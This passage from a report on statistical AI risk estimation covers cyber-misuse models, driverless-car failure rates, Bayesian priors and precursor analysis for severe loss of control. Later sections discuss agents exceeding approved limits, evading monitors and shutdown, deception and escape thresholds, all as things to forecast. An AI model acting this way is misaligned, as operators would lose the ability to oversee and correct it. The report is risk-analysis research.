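Errors multiply in the same way. If the experts could be wrong by a factor of two about each of the four main factors, the total could be wrong by a factor of about four if the errors are independent, and by a factor of 16 if they are all in the same direction. Someone who overestimates the number of gangs may well overestimate their success too. Murray and colleagues allow for this by picking one expert at random for each run of their simulation and drawing every factor from that expert's estimates.

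The width of an expert's range also matters. For quantities such as attempts per year, the simulation uses a distribution with this mean:

mean = (lowest + 4 × best guess + highest) ÷ 6

If an expert gives a lowest value of 20, a best guess of 50 and a highest value of 400, the mean is 103, about twice the best guess. In practice, the software adjusts the lowest and highest values to match the expert's stated confidence. An analyst who multiplied the best guesses would underestimate the expected harm whenever the ranges extend further above the best guess than below it, as they often do for quantities with no upper limit.

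### Nine cyber-attack scenarios

The method's main application so far is to cybercrime. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) builds nine scenarios, from amateurs redirecting invoices to state espionage against weapons makers. It measures all harm in dollars, and it measures AI capability with two benchmarks of security tasks.

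Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part, and they gave estimates for only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. That scenario alone has ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to give 50 estimates per round. The estimates for the other eight scenarios came from a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which answered as five invented experts. One human expert then checked its answers for implausible values.

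The best AI systems of October 2025 increased the expected harm over the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. An AI system that could solve every task in the two benchmarks would increase the harm further. The main factor behind the increase varied by scenario, but it was never the number of attempts per attacker. In the ransomware scenarios, the number of attackers and their successful attacks per year rose clearly for small companies but only slightly for large ones, so there was little sign that AI lets the same criminals attack bigger targets.

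Expected harm fell in two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies. The language model's explanation was that AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. That may be partly true, but some of the apparent fall comes from how the model expressed uncertainty. Its ranges were often narrower and more symmetric than those in the baseline, which can lower the mean even when the best guess rises. In the example above, changing the range to 40 to 80 and raising the best guess from 50 to 60 lowers the mean from 103 to 60.

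Only the ransomware scenario with human estimates allows a comparison between the experts and the language model. The model's probabilities differed from the experts' by less than 6% on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. As a result, the experts' increase in total harm could be more than ten times the model's. If the same gap exists in the other scenarios, their results are far below what experts would have estimated. The experts were not necessarily right, though, and their answers were inconsistent. One gave a factor a value only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

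Test scores are also only loosely linked to real attacks. On one benchmark, whose tasks the researchers ranked from 1 (easiest) to 47, the best AI system had solved tasks 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. The method needs a single level, so they added up those ranks to get 113, then found the longest run of tasks, starting from the easiest, whose ranks added up to no more than that (1 + 2 + … + 14 = 105). They therefore treated the system as able to solve every task up to 14, although it had solved only two of those and three much harder ones. Neither benchmark tests social engineering, which is central to the phishing scenario with the largest increase.

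Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. The models are more useful for finding which factor a forecast depends on, and so where better evidence or a new safeguard would make the most difference. The models would also need new benchmarks once AI systems solve every task in the current ones, because two such systems would get the same estimate even if one were much more capable.

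### Attackers and defenders who adapt

The cyber models describe how attackers gain from AI but leave out how defenders respond. In the invoice example, suppose banks start holding large payments to new accounts for a day, which cuts the last step's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.1. Expected harm then falls from $16.2 million to $3.2 million, almost back to its level without AI.

The gangs would adapt too. If they switched to payments of $12,000, which the banks don't hold, the last step would return to 0.5 and the expected harm would be $5.4 million. The new rule would still prevent two thirds of the harm, but an analyst who assumed no change in the gangs' methods would have predicted four fifths. Criminals do change their methods. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues mention a ransomware group that used to encrypt victims' files as well as steal them, and now increasingly just steals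 them.

The number of attackers may also depend on how well attacks work, since easier success should attract more people, but the method estimates the two separately. If AI brought the number of gangs to 400 instead of 250, the total in the table would be $25.9 million.

The models also assume that attackers have full access to the AI system's dangerous capabilities. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that attackers get past the system's safeguards. An analyst should apply this probability to the increase in harm, not the total, because gangs without AI still commit fraud. If half the gangs get access, and those gangs are otherwise typical, the expected harm is halfway between $3.0 million and $16.2 million, or $9.6 million.

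A misuse forecast therefore becomes outdated when either side changes its behaviour, even if AI systems stay the same, so analysts need to compare it regularly with what happens. Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and yearly losses hardly change, that is strong evidence that something in the model is wrong. One of their ransomware models predicts that once AI systems solve every task in one of the benchmarks, attacks per gang will rise enough that security firms should be able to see it. If the rise does come, however, it will be hard to say how much of it AI caused, because AI capabilities and criminal methods are changing at the same time.

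### Malfunction rates that follow use

A malfunction model can start from actual failures. Hong, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, studied test cars in California, where companies reported the date of every disengagement and the monthly mileage of every car. They used a recurrent-event model, which follows each car through repeated events instead of stopping at the first. For car i on day t:

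expected events per day = λ₀(t) × xᵢ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the distance the car drives that day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the rate per thousand miles, which all cars in the fleet share. A car that stays in the garage has an expected count of zero, and one that drives 200 miles when λ₀ is 0.1 has an expected count of 0.02. The expected total for the fleet is the sum of these counts over all cars and days. The analyst chooses the curve λ₀ that makes the observed dates most probable.

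The curve can slope downward because engineers fix faults as they find them. Reliability engineers call this reliability growth. One of the standard curves, the Musa-Okumoto model, assumes that every expected failure reduces the rate by the same proportion. If the starting rate is a and the proportion is b, then after an amount of use T

rate = a ÷ (1 + abT)
expected failures so far = ln(1 + abT) ÷ b

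Suppose an AI agent begins with 4 failures per thousand tasks, and each failure leads to a fix that lowers the rate by about 2%. The model gives 110 expected failures in the first 100,000 tasks, after which the rate is 0.44 per thousand. For the next 100,000 tasks, it gives 32. An analyst who applied the average rate from the first period to the second would predict 110.

### Four fleets from 2017 to 2019

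Hong and colleagues fitted several such curves to the disengagement data for the four fleets in the previous section. Between December 2017 and November 2019, the fitted rate fell from about 0.2 to 0.05 per thousand miles at Cruise and from about 10 to 0.1 at Pony AI, while Zoox's rate stayed at about 0.6. Hong and colleagues also describe Waymo's rate as falling, from about 0.1 to 0.05. These results are dated, since they concern early software with a human driver ready to take over.

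Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is less impressive than it looks because the high starting rate is based on very little driving. All its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove only about ten miles a day. Waymo's improvement is also uncertain. The published parameters imply a rate that rose from about 0.08 to 0.09 in the first eight months and then fell to 0.06. This is consistent with Pan and colleagues' finding of no clear trend in Waymo's monthly totals.

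Hong and colleagues used data on individual cars to test whether some cars in a fleet were more prone to disengage than others, which monthly totals can't show. They gave each car its own multiplier, with an average of one, and estimated how much the multipliers varied. They found almost no variation in any fleet (the p-values ranged from 0.84 to nearly 1). The test could miss modest differences where events were few. Cruise, for example, had about one event for every two cars. Still, the result makes differences between cars an unlikely reason for the extra monthly variation at Waymo and Pony AI.

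### Crash rates of driverless cars

More recent studies count crashes of driverless cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises two comparisons between Waymo and human drivers. Over 7.1 million miles, Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 80% lower than the human rate, and its rate of police-reported crashes was 55% lower. In the second comparison, which covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash, the largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections.

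Insurance claims show the same pattern as crash reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that over 25.3 million miles in four cities, Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general, and 86% and 90% fewer than people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance. Claims and crash reports leave out different events, so their agreement makes it less likely that a gap in the records explains the result.

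Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, according to the same source. Mengesha and colleagues had put the total at about 170 million, so the main uncertainty in their industry-wide mileage is Waymo's share of it.

These rates are comparable only if they count the same kind of crash. The federal reports gave more than five self-driving incidents per million miles for 2025, while Abraham and colleagues cite about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers. The federal count includes minor damage that a human driver might never report to the police, so these figures don't show that self-driving cars are more than twice as dangerous. The Waymo studies are more informative because they compare similar events for self-driving cars and human drivers, and the 7.1-million-mile study also corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting.

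Such studies need mileage data from the operator, and not every operator publishes it. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids this by comparing the mix of crash types instead of the rates. If all crashes fall by half and intersection crashes fall by 90%, the share of intersection crashes drops to a fifth of what it was. But the share would also drop if intersection crashes stayed the same and other crashes became five or more times as common. Engineers can use the mix to decide where to look for problems, but a risk estimate needs a crash rate, which can't be calculated from the mix alone.

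### From disengagements to collisions

Disengagements are far more common than collisions, so combining them in one model provides more data. Pan and colleagues warn against doing this without an explicit model of severity. Suppose a fleet has 80 disengagements and 5 collisions per million miles. The company then tells its test drivers to intervene less often, after which disengagements fall to 40 and collisions rise to 10. The combined count drops from 85 to 50, so the fleet appears safer even though its collision rate has doubled.

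The two counts can enter one model if the analyst estimates q, the share of disengagements that would have ended in a collision if the driver had not taken over. The expected number of collisions without a driver is then

collisions = recorded collisions + q × disengagements

With the original counts, this gives 5.8 collisions per million miles if q is 1% and 13 if q is 10%. At $40,000 of damage per collision, the expected harm per million miles is $232,000 or $520,000. The disengagement count is the same in both cases, so q can't be determined from it. The analyst could estimate q by simulating what each car would have done next.

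The value of q also changes over time. Nervous test drivers take over in many harmless situations, which makes q small, while drivers who trust the car intervene only when a collision is close. The average damage also needs a separate check, because the collisions drivers prevent may be mostly slow ones, while the fast ones still happen.

### New versions and new conditions

A reliability-growth curve assumes that a system stays much the same over time, apart from having a few faults removed. A new version of an AI system can break this assumption by introducing faults or behaving differently in situations that used to be safe. Pan and colleagues treat every change to a model, its tools or its permissions as a repair whose effect someone has to check. Evidence about the old version may no longer apply to the parts the change affects.

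Checking whether a new version fails more often than the old one takes many tasks. Suppose the agent whose failure rate had fallen to 0.44 per thousand tasks is updated, and the new version fails eight times in 10,000 tasks. The observed rate has almost doubled, but the evidence that the new version is worse is still weak. At the old rate, 10,000 tasks would produce 4.4 failures on average, and they would produce eight or more about 8% of the time. A company that releases updates every few weeks may replace a version before it has enough data to judge it.

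One response is to share information between versions. The analyst fits

log(expected failures) = log(use) + a + b × version + c × conditions

where b measures the change that came with the new version and c the effect of, say, night driving or unfamiliar software tools. All versions then help to estimate c, and each version needs only its own b. This works if difficult conditions are about equally difficult for every version. An update that improves night driving breaks that assumption, and the analyst then has to estimate the effect of night separately before and after it.

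New conditions cause a similar problem even when the software stays the same. The 25.3 million miles behind the insurance results came from San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. Those miles contain little information about driving on snow, so applying the same rate to next year's miles in a northern city would be a guess. The same problem arises when an agent that has only sorted email gets access to payments, because it could not have mishandled a payment in its earlier tasks.

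Systems that modify themselves would make versions even harder to track. Pan and colleagues recommend recording a new version whenever such a system keeps a change, testing that version independently, and comparing failure rates before and after. They would also require a person to approve any change with serious consequences. Comparing versions of ordinary agents requires a log that links every failure to the version, the tools and permissions in use, and the number of tasks run. No public collection of agent field records includes all of this.

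## How can a class with few or no severe incidents be estimated?

Severe loss of control, in which operators cannot regain control of an AI system, is the hardest class to model because there are no past events to count. The method for misuse can't be used here because it starts from the harm attackers did without AI, and Murray and colleagues point out that loss of control has no such baseline. Realistic tests could in principle replace the missing history, but *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) describes testing in near-real conditions as intractable. An analyst has to work from periods without severe incidents, similar systems and minor incidents, and needs more assumptions than for the other classes.

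### What zero incidents show

If the expected number of incidents is m, a Poisson process produces none with probability e^(−m). This probability falls to 5% when m is about 3. After an exposure of t with no incidents, therefore,

95% upper bound on the rate ≈ 3 ÷ t

Suppose a company's agents have run 10 million tasks without a severe incident. The upper bound on the severe incident rate is then 3 per 10 million tasks. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no severe incidents would have been less than 5%. If the agents run 100 million tasks next year, the record is compatible with an expected count of zero to 30 severe incidents. To lower the bound to one per billion tasks, the company would need 3 billion tasks without a severe incident.

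*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that, for AI systems in general, harm that is unlikely in one interaction becomes likely somewhere among all users over a year. If severe incidents occur at a rate of one per 100 million tasks, the chance of at least one in 50 million tasks is 39% (1 − e^(−0.5)).

The same paper mentions deliberately using an upper bound as a cautious estimate. This is reasonable for deciding whether to allow a deployment, but it doesn't work as an expected value. In the example, it would add 30 severe incidents to next year's forecast even though the company has never had one.

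For an event that could happen only once to the whole world, the natural unit of exposure is a calendar year. Four years without such an event give an upper bound on its rate of 0.75 a year, which excludes almost no plausible rates.

### Exposure that may not count

The bound assumes that every past task could have produced a severe incident at the same rate as future tasks. Suppose agents have completed 100 million tasks without a severe incident: 90 million by agents that could only read documents, 9 million by agents with narrow permissions, and 1 million by current agents with broad permissions. Counting all the tasks gives a bound of 3 per 100 million. If only the current agents could have escaped their operators' control, the bound is 3 per million, a hundred times higher. An analyst who excludes the read-only tasks and counts each narrow-permission task as a tenth of a current one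 has 1.9 million effective tasks and a bound of 1.6 per million. The analyst can't estimate these weights from the data, because none of the three groups has had a severe incident.

Tasks also differ in length. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) warns that a loss-of-control rate measured at one step limit is not a hazard per attempt. Suppose that at each step an agent has a 2% chance of stopping safely and a 0.1% chance of breaking out of its permitted limits. With no step limit, it breaks out in 0.1 ÷ 2.1, or 4.8%, of its runs. For the same agent, a test that ends every run after 20 steps will record 1.6%, and one that allows 200 steps will record 4.7%. Finding no incidents on short tasks is therefore weak evidence about long ones.

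### Choosing a prior

A Bayesian analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the rate before seeing the data. For Poisson counts the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which acts like an earlier record of a events in b units of exposure. After n new events in exposure t,

estimated rate = (a + n) ÷ (b + t)

With no events the estimate is a ÷ (b + t), which shrinks as quiet exposure accumulates but never reaches zero.

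The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's handbook on parameter estimation has an example with one event in 4.89 reactor-years, where the highest of three estimates is almost twice the lowest. Simple division gives 0.20 events per reactor-year. The Jeffreys prior, a standard choice for analysts who want the data to dominate, adds half an event and no exposure, which gives 1.5 ÷ 4.89 = 0.31. An informative prior gives 0.16, which is equivalent to adding about 1.5 events and 10.6 reactor-years to the data (2.5 ÷ 15.5).

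The handbook's other example is more relevant to severe loss of control because it has no events. US plants had run for 2,102 reactor-years without a small pipe-break accident, in which a reactor slowly loses its coolant. The handbook compares a lognormal prior and a gamma prior with the same variance and the same mean, about 27 accidents per ten thousand reactor-years. After updating on the accident-free record, the estimate is 3.5 per ten thousand with the lognormal prior and 0.76 with the gamma prior.

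The two priors differ in how much probability they give to very low rates. Before any data, the gamma prior gives a 32% probability that the rate is below one per 100,000 reactor-years, while the lognormal gives about one in 2,000. A long record without events shifts belief toward low rates, where the gamma prior has far more probability. An analyst can't tell from the record which prior is better, because both estimates are well below the zero-event bound of 14 per 10,000. Asking experts only for an average and a spread therefore leaves out the part of the prior that matters most, which is how much probability it gives to very low rates.

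For severe loss of control, experts would still disagree after any plausible period without an event. Suppose one expert's prior is equivalent to having observed half an event in 50 years and another's to half an event in 5 years, so their initial estimates are 1% and 10% a year. After three years without an event, the estimates fall to 0.9% and 6.3%. It would take 40 such years in total for the higher estimate to fall to twice the lower one.

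Severity needs a prior as well. *Dark Speculation* (2025) examines the compound Poisson process, a standard insurance model that adds up random losses from a random number of events. The analyst has to specify the distribution of losses before the first event has happened. Years without an event lower the estimated rate, but they provide no information about how bad an event would be.

### Partial pooling

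With partial pooling, similar systems supply the prior instead of an expert, and each system's estimate moves toward the group's average rate, μ. The formula becomes

estimated rate = (α + n) ÷ (α/μ + t)

where α measures how alike the systems are. Their true rates vary around the average with a relative standard deviation of 1/√α, so a large α means that they are nearly the same. The system's own record has a weight of t ÷ (t + α/μ), and the group average has the rest.

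In this invented example, the group average is 2 incidents per million tasks and α is 2, so the group average gets as much weight as 1 million tasks of an agent's own record.

| Agent | Tasks | Incidents | Own rate per million | Partially pooled rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 million | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| B | 0.5 million | 5 | 10 | 4.7 |
| C | 20 million | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| D | 20 million | 60 | 3 | 3.0 |

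Agents A and C both have clean records, but only C has done enough to show that it is much safer than average.

Engineers use partial pooling for products that seldom fail. *Prediction of Future Failures for Heterogeneous Reliability Field Data* (Lewis-Beck, Tian and Meeker, 2021) applies it to cracked steam-generator tubes at nuclear plants, hard drives and warranty returns. Earlier studies of such tubes pooled data from many plants because each had too few failures, and they assumed that the failure curve had the same shape at every plant. Partial pooling lets engineers forecast a range for each plant, including those with few failures.

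### What hard drives show about partial pooling

The cloud storage company Backblaze publishes daily records of its drives. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, used these records to follow 504,624 drives across 99 models, and 31,881 of the drives failed. Even among models with at least 500 drive-years of use, the least reliable failed at about 95 times the rate of the most reliable, after adjusting for age.

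Because the models differ so much, an average across them contains little information about any one of them. Amer and Long first predicted each model's rate from its manufacturer, capacity, year of introduction and whether it was filled with helium. The estimated α was about 1.3, so this prediction had the same weight as about 1.3 failures. By the time a model was expected to have had 12 failures, its own record had 90% of the weight.

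They tested the method by fitting it to the data up to each December from 2017 to 2025 and predicting the following year's failures, given how long the drives actually ran. They judged the forecasts by log score, which rewards giving a high probability to what happened. Partial pooling scored better than one common age curve in eight of the nine test periods. The common curve predicted 36% too many failures overall, because unreliable early drive models dominated the data. The partially pooled total was within 1% of the 24,975 failures that occurred.

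The total was close because large errors in opposite directions partly offset each other. The partially pooled forecast was 60% too high for 2018, 135% too high for 2020 and 31% too low for 2023. Amer and Long also used the test years while developing their forecasting models, so the test data were not entirely new. The comparison was with full pooling, so it shows that the differences between models matter, but not how much partial pooling improves on a separate rate for each model.

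Another version of the model shows that estimates can be far too high when the curve for a group with few failures is allowed to vary too much. It gave each drive model its own wear-out curve and predicted 4.5 million failures for 2019, when 2,048 occurred. Nearly all the predicted failures came from one Toshiba drive model, which had eight failures in the data before 2019 and nine during that year.

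Two other results suggest that severe AI incidents will be hard to estimate. For drive models with long records, forecast ranges that should have contained 95% of the yearly counts contained only 44%, because failure rates rose and fell together across whole fleets and whole models. Adding this shared variation to the forecasts raised the figure to 92%. For drive models with no history, the method predicted 769 failures and there were 126. Two Seagate models in 2020 caused most of this error, with 587 predicted failures and 43 actual ones. A newly released AI system also has no history, but drive analysts had dozens of older models and thousands of failures to learn from.

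### Which AI failures can borrow from each other?

Partial pooling assumes that, before seeing the data, the analyst has no reason to expect a higher rate in one group than in another, apart from differences the model already includes. Misuse, malfunction and loss of control don't meet this condition because they arise so differently. If they were pooled, a decline in invoice fraud could lower the estimate for severe loss of control, which would make no sense.

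Three classes are also too few to estimate well how much the true rates vary between classes, which determines the amount of borrowing. Even if an analyst knew all three rates exactly, and their logarithms followed a bell curve, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation would run from about half the observed value to more than six times it. With 99 groups, like the hard drives, it would run from 0.88 to 1.16 times the observed value. With three classes, the analyst's prior for the variation would largely decide how far to draw the estimates together, although the output would look like a result from data.

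Borrowing among systems within one class is easier to defend. Coding agents from several developers all run tasks and can exceed their instructions in similar ways. The analyst can also include known differences between systems. Amer and Long did this with capacity and manufacturer in the drive study, which removed 60% of the unexplained variation between drive models. For an agent model, sensible candidates are the three features Apollo Research proposes for managing loss of control: the setting in which a system works, the tools and resources it can reach, and the permissions it has. Outsiders can observe these more easily than a system's goals.

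However, partial pooling only shares existing information among agents. If ten agents have all had no severe incidents, the estimated group average depends on a prior, just as a single agent's rate does. Partial pooling is more useful for minor loss-of-control incidents, where some agents have many and others few. The estimated rates of minor incidents can then be the starting point for a precursor model.

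### Building up from minor events

A precursor is a minor event that could have become severe with further failures. Between May and September 2026, leading AI developers disclosed cases in which their agents exceeded the limits operators had approved. According to *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, the UN's scientific panel on AI treated the largest case as an early warning of loss of human control and called for incident reporting like that in aviation and medicine.

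US nuclear regulators have had such a system since 1979, and they also calculate how close each event came to an accident. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes the steps.

1. Plants report failures of safety equipment and other departures from their licensed design, as the law requires.
2. Reviewers compare each report with a list of warning signs, such as a loss of outside power. About 85% of reports go no further.
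3. For the rest, analysts use a model of the plant's safeguards. They treat whatever failed as failed and give the remaining safeguards their usual chances of failing. The result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the event would have gone on to damage the reactor core.
4. If equipment was broken but nothing happened that required it, analysts calculate how much the chance of core damage rose while it was out of order.
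5. An event generally counts as a precursor if the result is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand.

The estimated rate of severe accidents is then

severe rate ≈ sum of the escalation probabilities ÷ exposure

Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, reports that reviewers selected 169 precursors from about 19,400 plant reports for 1969 to 1979. These implied 2.3 cases of severe core damage per thousand reactor-years. The 58 precursors of 1980 and 1981 were individually less dangerous and implied 0.16 cases per thousand reactor-years, about a fourteenth of the earlier rate. A plain count of precursors would not have shown this drop, which came after plants had improved their equipment and added safeguards following the Three Mile Island accident of 1979.

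The estimate can depend heavily on a few events. In 1985 the programme analysed 63 precursors, one of which had a conditional probability between 1% and 10%. If each event is assigned the logarithmic midpoint of its band, that one event accounts for more than four fifths of the year's total, so misjudging it would affect the estimate more than misjudging all the others combined.

Changes in the method can also look like changes in safety. In 1987 there were 63 precursors, but only 33 reached the one-in-a-million threshold that the programme had just introduced. Because the criteria and models changed so often, Sattison considers it inappropriate to infer overall risk trends from the programme's reports.

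The programme also had to decide how finely to divide the data for its plant models. It began with one set of models for each of the two US reactor types, moved to seven classes of plant in the mid-1980s, and had 75 plant-specific models by 1994. Sattison describes a trade-off between very specific models, which have too little operating data behind them, and very general ones, which give limited insight.

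### Precursors to severe loss of control

An analyst can apply the same arithmetic to AI agents. Suppose three safeguards can stop a minor incident from becoming severe: a monitor that flags unauthorised actions, limits on the agent's credentials, and a shutdown procedure. They fail one time in 10, one in 20 and one in 50. If the failures are independent, one minor incident in 10,000 becomes severe, so 2,000 minor incidents a year would lead to an expected 0.2 severe ones a year.

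Independence is doubtful here because an agent that can get past the monitor may also be good at getting past the other safeguards. If each safeguard then fails once in 10 times, one incident in 1,000 escalates and the forecast rises tenfold to 2 severe incidents a year. A year with no severe incidents wouldn't rule this out, because there would still be a 14% chance of such a year. It would rule out worse cases. For example, if the last two safeguards each failed once in 5 times, there would be an average of 8 severe incidents a year and only a 0.03% chance of a year with none.

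If none of 2,000 minor incidents escalated, the 95% upper bound on the chance of escalation is 3 ÷ 2,000, or 0.15%. The bound holds only if the minor incidents resemble those that could become severe. If an agent archives the wrong emails, for example, the incident adds to the count but probably could never have become severe.

The nuclear programme also has more reliable incident reporting than AI analysts do, and better knowledge of its safeguards. Sattison describes compliance with reporting requirements as virtually absolute, because inspectors work permanently at every US plant and penalties are severe. The Loss of Control Observatory's counts depend on what users post. Nuclear analysts estimated the probability that a safeguard would fail from how often equipment failed and how often it had to work. An AI company could do this for a monitor by planting violations and counting how many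 it catches, but it would be much harder to stage a realistic test of whether a highly capable agent can resist being shut down.

Without escalation probabilities, an analyst can still rank the precursors. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes tracking seven indicators, including deception, avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources without permission. Its warning levels run from 0, where no indicators have been observed, to 5, where control mechanisms have broken down. Isolated incidents in real use belong at level 2. At level 4, such incidents are widespread, cause measurable harm and show strategic concealment, and a single case combines three or more indicators. The scale helps separate trivial incidents from worrying ones, but it doesn't measure exposure or assign probabilities, so moving from level 2 to level 3 doesn't correspond to any particular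 increase in risk.

### Borrowing from other technologies

When AI data are missing, an analyst can start with data from a similar technology. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) describes two versions of this approach, with the example of a warehouse where an AI-driven robot takes over picking goods.

In the simpler version, the analyst assumes that the AI system behaves like the one it replaces, then refits the distribution as AI data arrive. A goodness-of-fit test shows whether the old type of distribution still fits the new data. If it doesn't, the analyst tries one that makes extreme values more likely.

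The other version allows for unfamiliar failures from the start. Most outcomes follow the old distribution, but with a small probability ε the outcome comes from a heavy-tailed distribution:

AI distribution = (1 − ε) × old distribution + ε × heavy-tailed distribution

Suppose an ordinary failure costs $10,000 on average, an extreme one costs $2 million, and 1% of failures are extreme (ε = 1%). The average loss is then $29,900, and two thirds of it comes from extreme failures that nobody has yet seen. Even after 100 failures with no extreme case, ε could still be as high as about 3%. Perrier suggests using expert judgement for ε and for how heavy the tail is. The assumed tail can matter as much as ε. With the generalised Pareto distribution, the usual choice for extreme losses, raising the shape parameter from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the average extreme loss by five, and at 1 the average becomes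 infinite.

Proxies suit some classes better than others. Fraud existed before AI, so estimates of AI fraud can start from older fraud losses. Severe loss of control has no close equivalent. A computer worm can spread beyond its author's control, but it doesn't look for new ways to avoid removal.

A proxy is easier to defend for estimating severity than for estimating rate. If an agent shuts down a cloud service, the cost to customers should resemble that of other outages of the same length, whatever caused them. But records of ordinary outages can't show how often agents will cause outages, or whether an agent would prevent engineers from restoring the service.

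### The threshold argument

Precursors, proxies and priors based on past systems are useful only if the past is informative about severe incidents, and there is a serious argument that it isn't. An AI system may need certain abilities and resources before it can escape human control, such as obtaining its own computing power and evading shutdown. Until it has them, operators can contain its misbehaviour however often it occurs, but afterwards a single failure might be enough to cause a severe incident. The number of severe incidents would therefore stay at zero at first, whether minor incidents rose or fell, and could later increase suddenly without any change in the trend of minor incidents.

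Apollo Research makes a version of this argument. It uses "state of vulnerability" for a situation in which advanced AI systems have, or could acquire, enough capability, access and permissions to cause loss of control. A catalyst, either misalignment or a malfunction, would then trigger that loss. In these terms, minor incidents are evidence of how common catalysts are, but not of whether the world is in a state of vulnerability. If developers trained agents to disobey less often while customers gave them control of more important systems, minor incidents would become less frequent even as the risk of severe ones rose.

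Apollo Research considers it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat. It argues that economic and strategic pressure will lead to wider permissions, and that malfunctions will still occur even if developers solve misalignment. But it argues only that this will happen eventually, and gives no probability or date that an analyst could use in a yearly forecast.

*Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (Perrier, 2025) models the loss as zero while some parameter is below a critical value and very large once it is above. The chance of a catastrophic loss is then nearly the same as the chance of crossing the threshold, so an analyst should study the parameter rather than past losses. However, the model assumes the threshold, so it can't be evidence that one exists. The paper also doesn't settle what the parameter measures; candidates include computing resources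 and the degree of agency. In the paper's worked example, the system's new state grows with the square root of the distance past the threshold, so the damage starts near zero and increases from there, rather than producing a sudden catastrophe.

The Institute for Security and Technology considers a gradual loss of control more likely than a sudden one, with AI systems gaining influence across social, economic and decision-making domains. In that case, minor incidents should become more serious before a severe one occurs, so precursors would give a warning. The institute's view is a judgement, since no severe case exists to compare it with.

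There may also be many thresholds instead of one. A hospital, a bank and a software company give agents different permissions at different times. If each deployment becomes vulnerable separately, the total risk rises fairly smoothly even though the risk from each deployment jumps suddenly. This reply works for severe incidents that stay within one organisation. It is much weaker for a loss of control that could spread everywhere, because the first deployment to cross its threshold might be enough to cause it.

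Another reply is that minor incidents are still useful above the threshold. If a severe incident needs both a vulnerable setting and a catalyst, halving the number of catalysts halves the risk, other things being equal. A forecast can then use the trend in minor incidents to estimate the catalysts, but it still needs a separate estimate of the setting's vulnerability.

An analyst can include both factors by using two scenarios. Suppose there is a 10% chance that next year's systems will cross the threshold, after which one severe incident is expected every two years. Below the threshold, a precursor model gives 0.002 a year. The expected number is

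0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.052

Almost all of this total comes from the threshold scenario. If the chance of crossing the threshold is 1% instead of 10%, the total falls to 0.007. More data on minor incidents would mainly improve the estimate of 0.002, which hardly affects the total.

The most useful evidence would therefore be about the threshold. Capability tests can show whether systems can complete the individual steps of an escape, and company records can show how many agents have the permissions to attempt them. A steady rise in incidents where several safeguards fail, with no severe incidents, would support the gradual view. If systems went from failing most of these steps to completing nearly all of them within one model generation, past incident rates would be a poor guide to the next year.

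## How are the separate models combined into one risk estimate?

An analyst combines the class models by expressing each one's output as expected harm over the same period, for the same population and in the same unit, and then adding the results. The total can mislead if the analyst adds the wrong summary of each class, such as the median instead of the mean, or if most of the total comes from a class that nobody has measured.

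### From rates to a yearly total

The calculation has five steps.

1. Choose the period, the population and the unit of harm. The board wants to know how many dollars its own company will lose next year. The invoice-fraud model in an earlier section covered every company that the gangs target, so only this company's share of that model's $16.2 million belongs in the total.
2. Multiply each class's rate by next year's exposure to get the expected number of incidents.
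3. Attach a severity. An average is enough for expected harm, but questions about very large losses need the whole distribution.
4. Add the classes.
5. Repeat the calculation many times with different plausible inputs, to carry their uncertainty through to the total.

If class i has exposure Eᵢ, rate rᵢ and average severity sᵢ, the first four steps give

expected harm = E₁r₁s₁ + E₂r₂s₂ + E₃r₃s₃

These invented inputs produce the total of $2.42 million from the beginning of the report:

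| Class | Exposure next year | Rate | Expected incidents | Average harm | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake fraud | 2,000 approaches to staff | 5 per 1,000 | 10 | $200,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Self-driving crashes | 16 million miles | 0.5 per million | 8 | $40,000 | $320,000 |
| Agents exceeding instructions | 5 million tasks | 2 per million | 10 | $10,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | | 28 | | $2,420,000 |

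The actual loss will be higher or lower than this. If incidents are independent, the variance of the yearly loss is each class's expected number of incidents times its average squared severity, summed over the classes. If severities within each class follow an exponential distribution, whose average square is twice the square of its mean, the standard deviation of the total is about $0.91 million, and fraud accounts for 97% of the variance. Adding the three classes' standard deviations would give $1.1 million, which is too high because a bad year for fraud will often be an ordinary year for crashes.

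A sum also leaves out anything that nobody modelled. The nine cyber-attack scenarios from Murray and colleagues don't cover all cybercrime, so an analyst has to estimate how much of the wider category each one represents. For simplicity, their method omits the term that would normally cover unlisted ways for an attack to succeed. One remedy is to add a class called "other", with a rate based on how many past incidents fitted none of the classes.

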